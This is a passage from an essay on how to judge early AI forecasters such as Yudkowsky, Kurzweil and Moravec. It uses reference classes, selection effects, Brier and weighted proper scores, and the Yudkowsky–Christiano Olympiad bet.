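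A forecaster of the early 2020s will therefore look much better when compared with the researchers surveyed in 2022 than with those surveyed in 2016. Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Many of these researchers had never thought hard about dates and may have named a number of years that sounded suitable. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone moved three years further away. If people always say "six years from now", the group that happens to be asked six years before the event will look accurate.

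The wording of the question also affected the researchers' answers. In 2016 their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked instead about machines that could do every occupation, the median was 2138. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was 32 or 109 years earlier than the experts' median, depending on which question a grader picks.

#### Fellow futurists

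Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Eighteen came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and talked on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, where Yudkowsky was very active. His claim that AI would matter hardly distinguishes him from this group, since the coming "Singularity" was one of its main subjects. But his date of 2008 or 2010 was bold even within the group, since Kurzweil's was 2029.

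These eighteen forecasts provide much less evidence than eighteen independent ones would, because the forecasters read each other's work and argued with each other. Muehlhauser also warned that the collection may be biased. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute assembled it, and people from another social circle might have found quite different forecasts.

#### The forecasters who counted computing power

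The table compares Yudkowsky with three people who expected human-level AI and based their dates on the growth of computing power. They include Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computers match the processing power of a human brain in the 2020s | About right, by his own estimate of the brain |
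| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI in 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Legg | 2011 | An even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |

This is the least flattering comparison for Yudkowsky. The other three also thought that AI would be enormously important, so that belief doesn't set him apart. Unlike theirs, his predicted date has already turned out to be wrong. They also named the resource that companies went on to buy in vast quantities, while he was counting on a few clever engineers.

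But this comparison isn't entirely fair to Yudkowsky. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2020, so anyone who named a later date did better than he did up to then, whatever their reasons. Moravec's forecast in the table is about hardware, which is easier to predict than minds. He didn't expect robots to reason as well as people until about 2040. Legg had ten more years of evidence than Yudkowsky had in 2001, and when Legg made his forecast, the dates Yudkowsky had thought most likely had already passed.

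Hindsight also affects the comparison. We pick out the people who watched computing power because we now know that it mattered. If a new theory of the mind had produced AI in 2010, graders today would be comparing forecasters with the theorists. But a careful reader in the 1990s could have picked out the people who watched computing power without hindsight, which reduces this problem somewhat. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power.

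### Are futurists usually wrong?

A grader might compare Yudkowsky with futurists in general, including those who said little about AI. Two attempts to measure futurists' accuracy reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reported on a study he had asked Arb to carry out. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and critics often told him that people can't see that far ahead. To avoid choosing people who were famous for being right, he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their stories. The table covers the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

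| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous ones | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considered Asimov's track record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

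Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, examined well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that each had a poor record. Luu judged Kurzweil to be right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far in the future to check.

Karnofsky and Luu both chose their samples by a rule, which is better than picking names from memory, but the rules select different people. Karnofsky's three were famous as entertainers. They may still be an unusually good sample, since science fiction that depicts a ridiculous future tends not to become a classic. Many of Luu's forecasters became known for announcing large changes, and someone who predicts that the world will stay much the same is unlikely to appear on a list of well-known futurists.

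The grading differed as well. Arb left ambiguous predictions out of the hit rate, which raises Asimov's from 35% to 44%. It also had to guess what vague sentences meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that all aircraft would come under a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain". Arb first marked this as correct, partly because planes have autopilots, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader complained that it was outright wrong. Over hundreds of such decisions, a strict grader and a generous one will reach very different hit rates. Volunteers judged about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be at least weakly true, and far fewer of those for 2019, but even the 2019 result is higher than Luu's 7%.

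The third difference is what counts as "fine". Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark. He looked at how surprising the correct predictions were and decided that getting nearly half of the predictions right was good. To help judge this, Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. These ratings are useful, but the raters knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true can easily seem obvious in hindsight.

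Neither study used the forecasters' own probabilities, and a hit rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a forecaster is good. Karnofsky mentions a 2002 assessment of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had expressed 90% to 95% confidence and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that getting 45% right was still interesting. If they had given every forecast 95%, their Brier score would be 0.50, twice as bad as always saying 50%. If they had given every forecast 45%, it would be just under 0.25. The ideas would be the same, but a reader who acted on the 95% probabilities would have done much worse.

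This partly reconciles the two studies. Karnofsky mainly wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything worthwhile about the distant future, and a hit rate of 40% to 50% on surprising claims suggests that some can. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust. In Luu's judgment, people who applied one big idea to everything did badly on particular predictions even when the idea was correct. The more accurate people knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes. But Luu acknowledges choosing most of the more accurate people from memory, so the contrast is weaker evidence than the poor results from the Wikipedia list.

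### How often predictions of this kind come true

When we ask about a kind of prediction, we would naturally compare Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate with earlier forecasts that human-level AI was a decade or two away, which have a very poor record.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
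| 1962 | Good | Machines can tackle the hardest problems of science by about 1978 | No |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | No |
| 1970 | Good | An "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | No |

On this evidence, someone who heard in 2001 that human-level AI would probably arrive within ten years should have been very doubtful. But the base rate doesn't prove that it can never happen. If people repeatedly predict that something is twenty years away and it finally arrives, all but the last few predictions will have been wrong.

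The record of this class is also less clear than its reputation suggests. Critics often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including some that involve rough surroundings or meeting others face to face. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that success might take anywhere from five to 500 years. A grader who fills the class with the most extreme quotations will judge later forecasters against a worse base rate than the record justifies.

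Critics of AI belong in the comparison too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the day wouldn't lead to general intelligence. Most AI researchers ignored him, but Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. Today's AI systems descend from those networks. Neither man gave a date for human-level AI, so a comparison limited to dated forecasts would leave out two people who judged the field well.

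Yudkowsky planned to build the AI himself, so his estimate was also a project schedule and should be compared with the record of other ambitious projects. In 1958 the physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled nuclear fusion and that commercial power was about twenty years away. He had to withdraw the first claim within months. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers announced in 1981, fell well short of its aims. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings went much better, but governments gave them enormous budgets. Judging by these projects, a donor in 2001 should have expected a small institute to miss its target, whatever the donor thought about AI.

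A third possible comparison is with what else Yudkowsky's circle expected. The Extropians, who ran the mailing list and wanted technology to remove the limits on human life, were enthusiastic about digital money and betting markets for forecasts. Both now exist and handle billions of dollars. Many Extropians also looked forward to building things atom by atom, reviving frozen bodies and living for centuries, none of which has happened. Someone who grouped AI with the digital ideas would have expected more from it than someone who grouped it with the physical ones. People who propose this division today already know which group did well, so it may look more natural to them than it would have beforehand.

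### A panel for 2025

We can compare recent forecasts with predictions that other people recorded at the time. In a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, 421 people predicted around the start of 2025 how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results.

The next table compares the panel's median answer with the simplest rule, which is to predict no change. The last column is a skill score based on absolute rather than squared errors. The first five rows are test scores.

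| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
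| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −686% |

The panel beat "no change" on every question except the last, where its very poor score comes partly from dividing by the tiny error of "no change". On revenue, the panel loses to a different comparator. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion. That is also far too low, but it is closer than the panel's forecast, which has a skill of −29% against it.

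The panel also gave median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for computer security, 65% for acting without supervision, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to establish much.

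We can use this panel to see which of the mistakes in *AI 2027* were unusual. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but so was the panel. On revenue, it was more accurate than the panel. It predicted that the leading company alone would reach $18 billion a year by late 2025, more than the panel expected from three companies together, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. *AI 2027* was published a few months after the panel answered, when slightly more information was available, but that explains only part of the gap.

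The panel doesn't represent the public or AI researchers. Most of its members came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. *AI 2027* presents similar views, so beating this panel doesn't show that its forecasts would beat those of a panel of sceptics. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, also helped to write the analysis.

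Epoch AI compared the members who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the five tests, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A good forecast for 2025 therefore does little to show which group is right about the 2030s. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

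### Choosing before seeing the result

With early AI forecasters, the grader nearly always knows the outcome already. These rules limit how much that knowledge can influence the choice.

1. State the decision that the comparison is meant to inform. "Should a donor have funded this team in 2001?" calls for a class of projects, and "Whose forecasts should I read?" calls for a class of people.
2. Compare only people who answered nearly the same question at nearly the same time. If they never answered it, leave the space blank rather than guessing for them.
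3. Select them by a rule that a stranger could apply, such as everyone who gave a date for human-level AI on a certain mailing list between 1999 and 2001. Don't select them for having used the method that turned out to work.
4. Set a minimum number of cases, say 20, and use the narrowest class that reaches it. If two classes qualify, report both.
5. Always include a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". A forecaster who can't beat it hasn't earned much trust, however well she does against other people.
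6. Keep safe predictions and daring ones apart, and compare each group with its own base rate.
7. Give the list of comparators to somebody who disagrees with you about the forecaster, and ask for objections before calculating anything. An admirer of Yudkowsky will probably want to include the public, and a critic will want Moravec and Legg. If they can't agree, publish the result for each group and let readers see how far the verdict moves.

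## What one bold correct prediction shows about skill

Even a fair comparison can overstate a forecaster's skill if we only became interested in her because she turned out to be right, which is a selection effect. During the 2010 football World Cup, Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winners of eight matches in a row. Somebody tossing a coin has a 1 in 256 chance of doing that. But *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* notes that thousands of pundits were making predictions too. If 1,000 of them had guessed, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one finished with a perfect record. That pundit would have gone on television, and nobody would have checked how the others did.

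### How far one success should move us

Suppose 1,000 thinkers each make one bold prediction. Ten of them have real foresight and are right half the time. The other 990 are right 5% of the time. We should expect about five correct predictions from the people with foresight and about fifty from everyone else. If all we know about someone is that her prediction came true, the chance that she has foresight is about 9%. That is about nine times the 1% chance we would have given her beforehand, but she was still probably lucky.

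The same calculation is easier to extend if we use odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of success with foresight ÷ chance without it)

The odds that the forecaster has foresight start at 1 to 99. A success is ten times as likely with foresight as without it, so one success raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent success multiplies the odds by ten again, which gives 100 to 99, or about 50%.

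People who make bold predictions usually make more than one. Someone without foresight who makes five has a 23% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.95⁵). If we know only that at least one of a thinker's five predictions came true, the chance that she has foresight is 4%. If we know that exactly one came true, the chance is 0.8%, which is lower than the 1% we started with. Each failure roughly halves the odds that she has foresight, so four failures more than cancel one success. A grader's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether he has found the forgotten predictions.

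All these figures depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The table shows what happens when we change one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of foresight after one success | After two |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 50% |
| 1 thinker in 10 has foresight | 53% | 92% |
| 1 thinker in 1,000 has foresight | 1% | 9% |
| People with foresight are right 90% of the time | 15% | 77% |
| People without foresight are right 20% of the time | 2% | 6% |
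| People without foresight are right 1% of the time | 34% | 96% |

For early AI forecasters, the most important number is probably how often people without foresight are right. A claim that AI will matter someday has no deadline, so it has decades to come true, and someone guessing could have well above a 5% chance of being right. A claim that AI will matter by a particular year, and for a particular reason, is much harder to get right by luck.

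The 50% figure after two successes also assumes that the successes are independent, and two predictions that depend on the same investment boom are not. If a whole group shared a prediction, as the Extropians did about AI, we can't tell from its success which of them had foresight.

We shouldn't enter Yudkowsky's record in the formula as one success (AI matters) and two failures (his dates for nanotechnology and for his institute's AI), because his claims about AI overlap and he made many other predictions that nobody has counted. The formula is more useful for seeing what we would need to find out.

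### Economists who called extreme outcomes

Professional economists make a good test of these ideas because they forecast the same things repeatedly. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that one bold success can be evidence of poor judgment, meaning low average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts.

Suppose films earn $50 million on average, and a test screening suggests that a new one will earn $90 million. Half the variation in test screening results is noise, and half reflects real differences between films. A careful analyst therefore forecasts $70 million, halfway between the screening result and the average. A credulous analyst trusts the screening and forecasts $90 million. If earnings and noise both follow a bell curve, the credulous analyst's squared errors will be twice as large over the long run. But she will tend to be closer on the most extreme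 films, about one in twelve. If people remember only the hits and the flops, they will think she is the better judge.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and with the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists. According to Keohane's (2011) newspaper article *That guy who called the big one?*, they took the survey's forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. If the average forecast for inflation was 2.5%, anything above 3% or below 2% would have counted. They then compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

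In a survey of economists' forecasts, those who did better on extreme outcomes did worse overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first after forecasting high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He had visited a maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand, and concluded that people had plenty of money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rankings.

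A critic on the blog Daily Speculations complained that the study's three years of data was very little, and thought that its main result, a correlation of 0.53 between success on extreme outcomes and average error, was partly built into the measure. An economist who constantly makes extreme forecasts will catch more of the extreme outcomes and will also have larger errors the rest of the time, so some correlation is inevitable. This is a fair criticism of the 0.53 as a statistical discovery, but it weakens the practical warning less, because newspapers that celebrate whoever called the crash use much the same measure.

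Forecasters may also exaggerate on purpose to get noticed, rather than because of poor judgment. Denrell said that he and Fang chose the *Journal*'s survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), a study of the same newspaper's panel, cites research suggesting that professionals may gain by being more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. A reader who wants a good forecast should be wary in either case, but the difference matters when judging the forecaster, because someone who exaggerates for attention may privately hold a more accurate view.

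In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who foresee a wildly successful new technology. That is a large step from the survey data, which cover short-term economic forecasts, where "extreme" means 20% away from the average. Nobody has shown that people who were early about one technology are worse than average at forecasting others. The reason for suspicion still applies, because people who readily make extreme predictions will be right about more of the extreme events and wrong more often overall.

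Keohane's main example is Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned in 2006 that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. He was right, and became famous. In 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 all year and that the S&P 500 would fall below 600. Oil ended the year at nearly $80 and the S&P 500 at over 1,115. These are bad misses, but Keohane chose them to make a point, so as evidence they have the same limits as Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes.

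The selection effect may mislead even people who know about it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and asked them to bet on a new company. The participants recognized that the examples were biased, but were still misled by them.

### The forecaster's dilemma

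People usually ask who predicted an extreme event only after it has happened. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. A higher court later acquitted the scientists. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster's safest policy is to predict disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed how badly judging forecasters this way can distort comparisons between them.

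The simulation had 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero. Each can be thought of as the difference between one day's temperature and the normal temperature for that date. The "perfect" forecaster knows everything anyone could know in advance, which accounts for a third of the variation. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the average and always forecasts zero. The "extremist" knows everything the perfect forecaster does but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a huge error on a scale where 95% of outcomes are below 1.64. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error, where lower is better.

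| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall, but wins if we look only at the highest outcomes. This comparison also makes honest forecasters look too timid. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted it. Even a well-calibrated forecast will usually be too low on days of exceptional demand, because nobody could have foreseen all of it.

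In 2026 we know that AI has become a major industry, so we search old essays for people who said it would. We look less hard for people who wrongly said that some other technology would change everything. It is better to start from the forecasts and ask how often a person was right when she said that something would be enormous. Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping predictions by what happened causes a distortion, which grouping them by what the forecaster said avoids.

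#### Giving extreme events more weight

Someone may have good reason to care more about extremes. People in a town that floods once in ten years don't care much whether their forecaster is accurate about ordinary river levels. But counting flood years more heavily in her score encourages her to exaggerate. Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance of a flood this year, and her squared error is multiplied by ten if a flood comes. Her expected score is best if she says 53%. If only flood years count, it is best if she says 100%.

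Weighted proper scores avoid this by assigning a weight to each question and then scoring every question each year, whatever happens. Suppose that each year for ten years, the town asks whether the river will cover the footpath and whether it will reach the houses. The river covers the path in five of those years and also reaches the houses in one of the five. The town gives the house question nine times the weight of the path question.

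- Nadia always knows whether the path will flood but never expects the river to reach the houses.
- Owen gives the path 50% every year. He gives the houses 50% in the year they flood and 5% in the other years.
- Rhys says every year that the river is certain to cover the path and reach the houses.

| Forecaster | Average error, path | Average error, houses | Weighted score | Error on houses in the flood year alone |
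|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Owen | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Rhys | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |

Rhys wins if the town looks only at the flood year. He comes last under the weighted score, and Owen finishes ahead of Nadia, who would win if the questions counted equally. That is the right result for a town that cares mainly about its houses. Rhys can't benefit from his alarms because the nine false ones count against him.

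Lerch and colleagues used weighted scores that cover every possible threshold. When they gave more weight to the highest outcomes in their simulation, the scores ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last, as ordinary proper scores had. In several further tests, weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecast from a bad one. It is therefore essential to score every case, while weighting is an optional refinement.

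We usually lack the probabilities needed to calculate either kind of score for early AI forecasters. But a grader can still follow the principle by choosing the most important questions, such as whether a technology would transform the economy within 30 years, and recording what the forecaster said about every technology she discussed. The forecaster then gains credit for being right about AI and loses credit for false alarms.

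### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano made forecasts for a bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Their bet is a rare disagreement about AI in which both sides gave probabilities. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the terms. The AI had to exist before the contest and reach the gold standard under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano asked him, including by email, to name a higher figure in advance if he believed one, and then treated the forecast as 16%.

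OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold level on that year's IMO problems, working for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports. Christiano confirmed the result, and an online betting market on the question resolved to yes.

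Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster of AI. If you had thought the two equally likely to be better, you would now put Yudkowsky's chance at 67%. If you had favored Christiano by four to one, you would now favor him by two to one. Christiano called this doubling of the odds "1 bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

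Yudkowsky thought the gold medal was unlikely, giving it a 16% chance, so it would be misleading to say he predicted it. His Brier score on the question, where lower is better, is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Other people did better than Yudkowsky. One commenter put the chance at 30%. A trader bet the market down from 58% to 40%, but even 40% is two and a half times Yudkowsky's forecast. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have gone higher than 16%.

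Even a two-to-one update may be too large. Christiano's post originally said that a reader who had trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won. A commenter thought 1.05 times would be more sensible, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He wrote that the forecasts tested what each man had thought after a few hours, while the important question was whose general picture of AI was right.

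The terms were also less exact than the two percentages suggest. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, which is slightly easier than winning at that summer's contest. Christiano had at first given "end of 2025" less than 4%, but he raised his figure after looking at real Olympiad problems, as he explained in a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Using his earlier figure would give odds of more than four to one. The final figures are the fair ones to use because Christiano published them and invited changes before anyone knew the answer.

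It takes many bets like this one to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right and the two men made many similar bets. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in 16% of them and lose about an eighth of a bit in each of the rest. He would gain 0.05 bits per bet on average, so it would take about twenty bets to double the odds in his favor.

Christiano learned more about AI than about Yudkowsky from the medal. He had written beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff (a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) from 30% to perhaps 50%. An event can therefore change someone's expectations about the future without much changing whom they trust.

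### What the arguments add

Admirers of the early AI forecasters can reply with Bensinger's point that a thinker's arguments are also evidence. These results concern people who make many forecasts and leave little record besides numbers, whereas Yudkowsky, Good and Moravec published their reasons.

This is a serious reply. A reader in 2005 could have seen, without waiting for the inflation figures, that one busy clothing company was a flimsy basis for Sohn's forecast of national inflation. If a bold prediction comes with a much better argument, its success is less likely to be luck.

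Suppose that expert readers who don't know the outcome would approve the reasoning of 60% of the thinkers with foresight and 10% of those without it. If they approve the reasoning behind a bold prediction that came true, the chance that its author has foresight rises from the 9% calculated earlier to 38%. But readers who know the outcome, including anyone who first reads an old essay on AI in 2026, are easier to persuade. If they would approve the reasoning of 40% rather than 10% of the thinkers without foresight, their approval raises the chance only to 13%.

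A coherent argument doesn't by itself show that a forecaster had skill. Denrell thought Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, was thoughtful and had a coherent philosophy, but that his readers might still have been won over by a few successes. The selection effect applies to arguments as well as predictions, because we seldom go back to read well-argued essays about technologies that failed.

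Checking whether the event happened for the reasons the forecaster gave helps distinguish skill from luck. By that test, Moravec's success with computing power was less lucky than Sohn's with inflation, and Yudkowsky's plan for a small team gets no support. Events haven't yet tested Yudkowsky's separate argument that a mind able to improve itself would become extremely powerful.

When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes in their simulation much more predictable, the extremist's advantage disappeared and the best forecaster won even on the extreme cases. This suggests that people who say the early forecasters earned their success are in effect claiming that AI's importance was fairly predictable in 2000 for anyone who reasoned well. Several people did foresee its importance, but their dates for human-level AI ranged from about 2010 to about 2040, so the importance of AI may have been much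 easier to predict than the timing.

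## Weighing a correct claim of importance against mistaken details

Several early forecasters were right about AI's importance but wrong about the details. How much their correct claim makes up for their mistakes depends on how strong the claim was and on what they told people to do about AI.

### Four versions of the importance claim

"AI will be enormously important" can mean at least four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

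| Version | What would show it to be true | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deserves serious study now, even if it is decades away | Early work on it proves worth the cost | Probably true |
| AI will be a leading industry | Users, revenue and investment | True |
| AI will transform the economy | Growth many times faster than today's | Open |
| AI threatens human survival | A catastrophe, or strong evidence that one is likely | Open |

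The first version is partly advice, so it can be right even if AI never arrives, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down. Chris Olah, whom Matthews met at a conference in 2015, is one example in its favor. He more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and later co-founded Anthropic. Sceptics reply that AI companies would have paid for this research anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. If so, the subject was still worth studying, but the early researchers made less difference than they hoped.

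Judging by the user and revenue figures given earlier, the second version is true. The investment in AI infrastructure that Matthews expected for 2026 comes to about 0.6% of world output. Companies are spending this money in the hope of future returns, but few industries invest on that scale.

The third version needs far more. Some forecasters expect AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year, which would double its size in less than three years. At 2% a year, doubling takes about 35 years.

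The fourth is the hardest to settle, partly because "threatens" could mean a 5% chance of extinction or a 99% chance. Human survival to 2100 would be 95 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, so it would count heavily against Yudkowsky's near-certainty and hardly at all against the milder claim.

Forecasters who make the strongest claim don't automatically earn credit for the weaker ones. Garfinkel understood Yudkowsky's position in 2008 to be that AI would have very little effect on the world until a small team had a key insight, and that the team's system would take over soon afterwards. On that reading, Yudkowsky didn't predict that a large industry would grow first. He can fairly claim credit for saying that AI deserved study, but Anthropic's revenue is weak support for the rest of what he expected.

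### What Matthews thinks he got wrong

Matthews uses his own mistake to argue for giving early forecasters generous credit. When he wrote an article for the news site Vox after the 2015 conference, he feared that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for the world's poorest people. He now blames two habits of thought for this mistake.

One was to wait for mainstream institutions. He reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of that was happening. He has since concluded that these institutions are worse at prediction than he assumed, or have less reason to attempt it. Most computer scientists didn't foresee how well deep learning would work.

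The other was a dislike of anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews was willing to think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but not about a machine that could outwit people. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI didn't exist, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The case for AI therefore depended on abstract reasoning and on extending trends a long way. He still thinks such reasoning often fails, and cites the Extropians as an example.

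The people he met were willing to believe that AI might improve quickly and change nearly everything, and some of them staked their careers on it. Besides Olah, he names Amanda Askell, who later shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. He doesn't credit the group with the right estimate of the danger, since they disagreed with one another about it.

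This is a biased sample, as Matthews partly admits. He says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and the three people he names all became prominent. Two of them weren't yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015. A better test would compare what each person on the conference's attendee list believed then with what happened. Matthews also cites two forecasters from the same circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025, made at the end of 2024, were very accurate, though they underestimated revenue. That evidence doesn't rely on his memory of 2015, but he again chose people whose forecasts had gone well.

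Despite his praise, Matthews concludes only that he should listen to the arguments for startling AI forecasts, even when he expects them to be wrong. He compares them to the views of Edward Keenan, a historian who thought the Bolshevik Revolution was a minor event compared with what happened to the Russian countryside from 1928. Other historians could call Keenan crazy, but nobody would have called him a fool. Matthews still doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert any time soon.

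By this standard, Hanson and Yudkowsky both deserve credit, whichever of them won their 2008 debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, notes that both men thought machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century. Very few people were arguing about it at such length. One participant in the 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's record went further, and said that from about 2004 to 2014 he was the best person in the world to listen to on the risks of AI. (The same commenter later decided that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had probably been slightly better, and thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident throughout.)

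A sceptical reader of Matthews's essay doubted that the idea was so original, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had already introduced millions of people to the idea of a dangerous thinking machine. They had, but people can enjoy a film about killer robots without expecting real ones. Another reader admitted to having dismissed a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 as ludicrously optimistic, and now thought the AI safety community had been right about progress, whether or not it had made anyone safer.

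### Running ahead of the evidence

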